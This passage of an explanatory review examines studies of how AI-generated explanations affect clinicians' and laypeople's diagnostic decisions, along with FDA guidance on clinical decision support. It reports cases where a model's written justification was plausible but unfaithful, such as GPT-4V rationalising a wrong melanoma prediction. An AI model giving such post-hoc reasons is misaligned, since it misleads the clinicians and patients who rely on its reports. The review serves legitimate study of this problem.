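P = P_context, if |C| ≥ k and C has the same sign as P_context − P_fresh

P = P_fresh, otherwise

Suppose the fresh estimate is 40% and the estimate made with the previous assessment is 60%. If oxygen saturation has fallen by 4 points and the patient needs 2 more liters of oxygen a minute, but nothing else has changed, C is 2. With k = 2, the system reports 60%. If only the saturation had changed, C would be 1 and the system would report 40%.

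| Rule | Estimates that use the previous assessment | Share of changed estimates that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Always use it | 100% | 60.4% |
| EVLU, k = 2 | 5.6% | 46.9% |
| EVLU, k = 3 | 1.7% | 41.6% |

With k = 1 the share was still 58.4%. The improvement at k = 2 doesn't come just from accepting fewer revisions. EVLU accepted 258 of 3,503 revisions, and when Zeng and Zhang picked 258 at random instead, an average of 60.4% made the estimate worse.

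EVLU is therefore better than always using the previous assessment, but no better than making a fresh estimate each time. At k = 2, its average error was 0.05 points higher than that of the fresh estimates. It also requires two estimates for every prediction and a set of hand-written rules for each outcome. Zeng and Zhang tested it on only one model and one outcome.

Extending the rule to explanations would take more work. When the rule falls back on the fresh estimate, the system must also show the explanation written for that estimate. Otherwise, a doctor could see a 40% risk next to an argument for 60%. A free-text explanation can also carry over claims that none of the seven measurements could confirm or refute, such as "he has been getting frailer".

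## How clinicians respond to generated explanations

Doctors can check a system's explanation of a prediction against the patient's record, but they can't tell from the text what drove the prediction. Experiments on doctors therefore measure whether explanations help them accept right predictions and reject wrong ones. The main danger is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. None of the experiments below compared faithful explanations with unfaithful ones.

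### Written reasons and heat maps

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested written explanations on 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. An AI system suggested a single finding for each X-ray, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. The suggestion appeared alone, with a heat map of the image regions that influenced the model, with a written explanation, or with both.

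Average accuracy across all images did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, participants with only the written explanation were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with only the heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both.

Three radiologists also rated the medical correctness of each explanation, which Kayser and colleagues distinguish from faithfulness. Participants were misled most when a wrong suggestion came with a fairly correct written explanation. In these cases, they were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than when it gave no explanation.

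Checking that the patient's record supports an explanation is not enough to show that the diagnosis is correct. An explanation can describe real features of an X-ray but attach them to the wrong diagnosis. A doctor who checks for those features will find them and may then trust the diagnosis more.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favorable conclusion. The experiment included 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 published cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, for a total of 2,020 assessments. A control group of 24 had no AI help, while the others received GPT-4's output in one of three formats, with its mistakes left in.

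| Format | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 24 | 75% | 5.0 |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 30 | 65% (first diagnosis), 80% (any of the five) | 2.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, then a diagnosis | 23 | 80% | 12.2 |

Only step-by-step reasoning produced a statistically significant gain. It also outperformed the plain diagnosis by 7.2 points and the ranked list by 9.7.

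However, the radiologists who saw the reasoning also saw more accurate diagnoses from GPT-4, which was right in 16 of the 20 cases with the reasoning format and in 15 with the plain format. That one extra correct diagnosis could by itself raise a group's accuracy by up to 5 points, most of the 7.2-point difference.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this in two ways. In a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage. The advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. Accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with the ranked list, 89.6% with the plain diagnosis and 77.6% in the control group. The percentages suggest that only eight cases were left, so this check could easily have missed a real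 effect.

### When GPT-4 was wrong

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot the model's errors. Their figures on how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 don't clearly support this.

| Format | Right diagnosis, right explanation | Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation |
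|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list (first diagnosis) | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | No cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning gave its wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time, about as often as those who saw only the diagnosis. Both groups were much better at resisting errors than the group that saw a ranked list of diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the ranked list may have discouraged radiologists from thinking of other diagnoses.

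The reasoning group also accepted right diagnoses slightly more often when the explanation was wrong (94.0%) than when it was right (90.8%). Using the explanations to check the diagnoses should have produced the opposite pattern. The group may have recognized the right diagnosis and paid little attention to the argument for it.

These comparisons are rough. GPT-4 was wrong in only four cases with step-by-step reasoning, and the formats didn't all fail on the same cases. A radiologist who would have made the same mistake without help also counts as having followed GPT-4.

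### Skin lesions and laypeople

The largest of these experiments, Xu, Hu and colleagues' *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), compared 153 primary care physicians with 623 people who have no medical training. *Nature Medicine* published the study on August 4, 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The figures here come from the 2025 preprint, and the main ones match the published version's figures as reported in DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

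Participants saw an AI prediction and its confidence, either alone or with a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation. A separate image classifier made the predictions, and GPT-4V wrote the explanations. In half of the design, participants decided before they saw the AI's prediction, and in the other half they saw the prediction first.

The laypeople had to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from a harmless mole. Each saw 12 images, and the AI was right about ten of them. AI help raised their average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The changes, in percentage points, depended on the type of help:

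| Type of help | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations made laypeople follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. They gave the best overall result only because the AI was right five times out of six. If p is the share of predictions that are right, written explanations and bare predictions would do equally well when

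13.4p − 21.1(1 − p) = 8.6p − 14.6(1 − p)

which gives p ≈ 0.58. With an AI less accurate than that, laypeople would do better without the explanation, assuming they responded to it in the same way.

The laypeople were also poor judges of the text. When the AI was right, written explanations that dermatologists rated as low quality persuaded laypeople more than low-quality heat maps or similar images did. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that laypeople found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

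In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual mole for melanoma. GPT-4V was given this prediction and justified it by writing that the two halves of the mole didn't match. The explanation sounded reasonable because asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but it was not evidence of what the classifier had relied on.

### Were the physicians really resistant?

The physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images. Without help, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. AI help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with a written explanation, but this difference could be due to chance (P = 0.268). The study therefore doesn't show that physicians do best without an explanation, although Zewe's article gives that impression.

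When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed. Xu and colleagues see this as evidence that expertise protects doctors from bad advice. It may, but the physicians started at 11.5%, so their accuracy could not have fallen much. Replacing their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's would leave their score unchanged.

The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did. Both groups did the same task, so a difference in tasks can't explain this result, but one of the measures has a similar flaw. It classes people as "deferential" if all their right answers were on images that the AI also got right. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would get two given images wrong 0.885² ≈ 78% of the time, and could still be classed as deferential.

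The physicians' confidence correlated more closely with their accuracy when they had written explanations (0.494, compared with 0.084 without AI). The improvement held even when the AI was wrong. An explanation may help doctors judge when to be unsure without helping them find the right answer.

Showing the AI's prediction first made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group, but among doctors with written explanations it raised the share classed as deferential by 19 percentage points. Xu and colleagues recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. But Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions improved accuracy only if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis.

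### Does later work support the 2024 result?

Written explanations did the most harm when the AI was wrong, both for laypeople and in the study by Kayser and colleagues. The results for trained doctors are mixed. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses no more often with step-by-step reasoning than without it, and the primary care physicians' starting accuracy was too low for a good test.

Explanations can also help specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists, which weights melanomas and harmless moles equally, averaged 79.9% with only the AI's predictions and 82.7% with explanations as well. But only 34 of them improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

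Expertise probably explains part of the disagreement. The participants in the 2024 study knew enough to read an X-ray but were not specialists. Such readers may find an explanation plausible but be unable to tell that the image doesn't justify its conclusion. No study has tested this by giving the same cases and explanations to readers at every level, from laypeople to specialists.

### Preference is not accuracy

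Doctors tend to like written explanations, including ones that mislead them. In the study by Kayser and colleagues, 78% of participants ranked written explanations first or second among the four conditions, and only 23% ranked heat maps that high. They thought the AI with heat maps was on average 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, although the two were equally accurate. In the radiology experiment, participants rated all three formats about equally helpful, despite differences in accuracy.

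An earlier dermatology study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), found that explanations increased doctors' trust in the AI and confidence in their own diagnoses, which is desirable only if the diagnoses are accurate.

*Knowledge Graph Augmented Large Language Models for Disease Prediction* (Wang, Vinh and colleagues, 2025) reports the most lopsided preferences. The study trained small models to predict which diseases a patient would have at the next hospital visit. The training explanations followed links in a knowledge graph, a database of relationships between diseases, symptoms, drugs and genes. For 115 cases, a professor of medicine and an MD/PhD student compared the trained model's output with the same model's output before training. They preferred the trained model in 96.5% of cases for clarity, 94.8% for relevance and 98.3%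 for correctness.

These figures are weak evidence about the knowledge graph's effect. The untrained model got only 47% of its predictions right on the test set, compared with about 85% for the trained one. The raters saw each model's prediction and the patient's actual outcome, so they could have favored an explanation because it reached the right answer. A fairer comparison would be with a model trained on explanations written without the graph. Wang and colleagues trained one, but didn't show its explanations to the raters. The paper also describes a check of how well the raters agreed, but has symbols where the results should be.

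The preferences are even weaker evidence of faithfulness. A language model wrote the training explanations from a prompt that included the outcome, with instructions to reason as if the outcome were unknown and never to mention it. The trained model learned to imitate this text, so its explanations may read like careful independent reasoning. No experiment tested whether its predictions depended on the reasons it gave.

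Most of the medical students in EviGen's pilot preferred its explanations, but they did not have the records to check them against. In the study by Afolabi and colleagues, laypeople's trust in ChatGPT's replies was almost unrelated to physicians' ratings of their accuracy.

### What US regulators want clinicians to be able to review

United States law exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the Food and Drug Administration issued on January 29, explains the four conditions for this exemption. The software must not analyze medical images or certain signals, such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information and support a health professional's decisions about care. It must also enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily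 on the software.

Clinical AI software that fails the fourth condition can still reach the market, but it counts as a device and is subject to FDA oversight. The four conditions are law, but FDA's interpretation of them is not binding. The X-ray and skin tools in the experiments above would count as devices regardless of how good their explanations were, because they analyze images.

To meet the fourth condition, FDA recommends several kinds of information, which Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, summarize:

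- the software's purpose, intended users and required inputs
- a plain-language account of how the algorithm works, the data behind it and how well it did in clinical validation
- relevant facts about the patient, including what is unknown

The FDA also considers how urgent the decision is, because a doctor in a hurry has less time to question the advice. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems can meet the fourth condition, but not if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. Software that predicts in-hospital death from near-real-time measurements to guide immediate care also fails the condition. If a hospital used the model in the invented case that way, a better explanation would not exempt it.

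FDA doesn't use this field's terms for grounding, but its list mostly calls for record support, plus general information about the algorithm. It doesn't call for developers to show which of a patient's details determined a particular recommendation. The law's wording arguably does, because if the "basis" of a recommendation is whatever produced it, a doctor can review that basis only if the explanation is faithful. In the invented case, a doctor who reads that the man is at high risk because he is 81 can check his age and agree with the reasoning, but doesn't review the actual basis, the ward code.

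The rules may still change. In August 2026, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.
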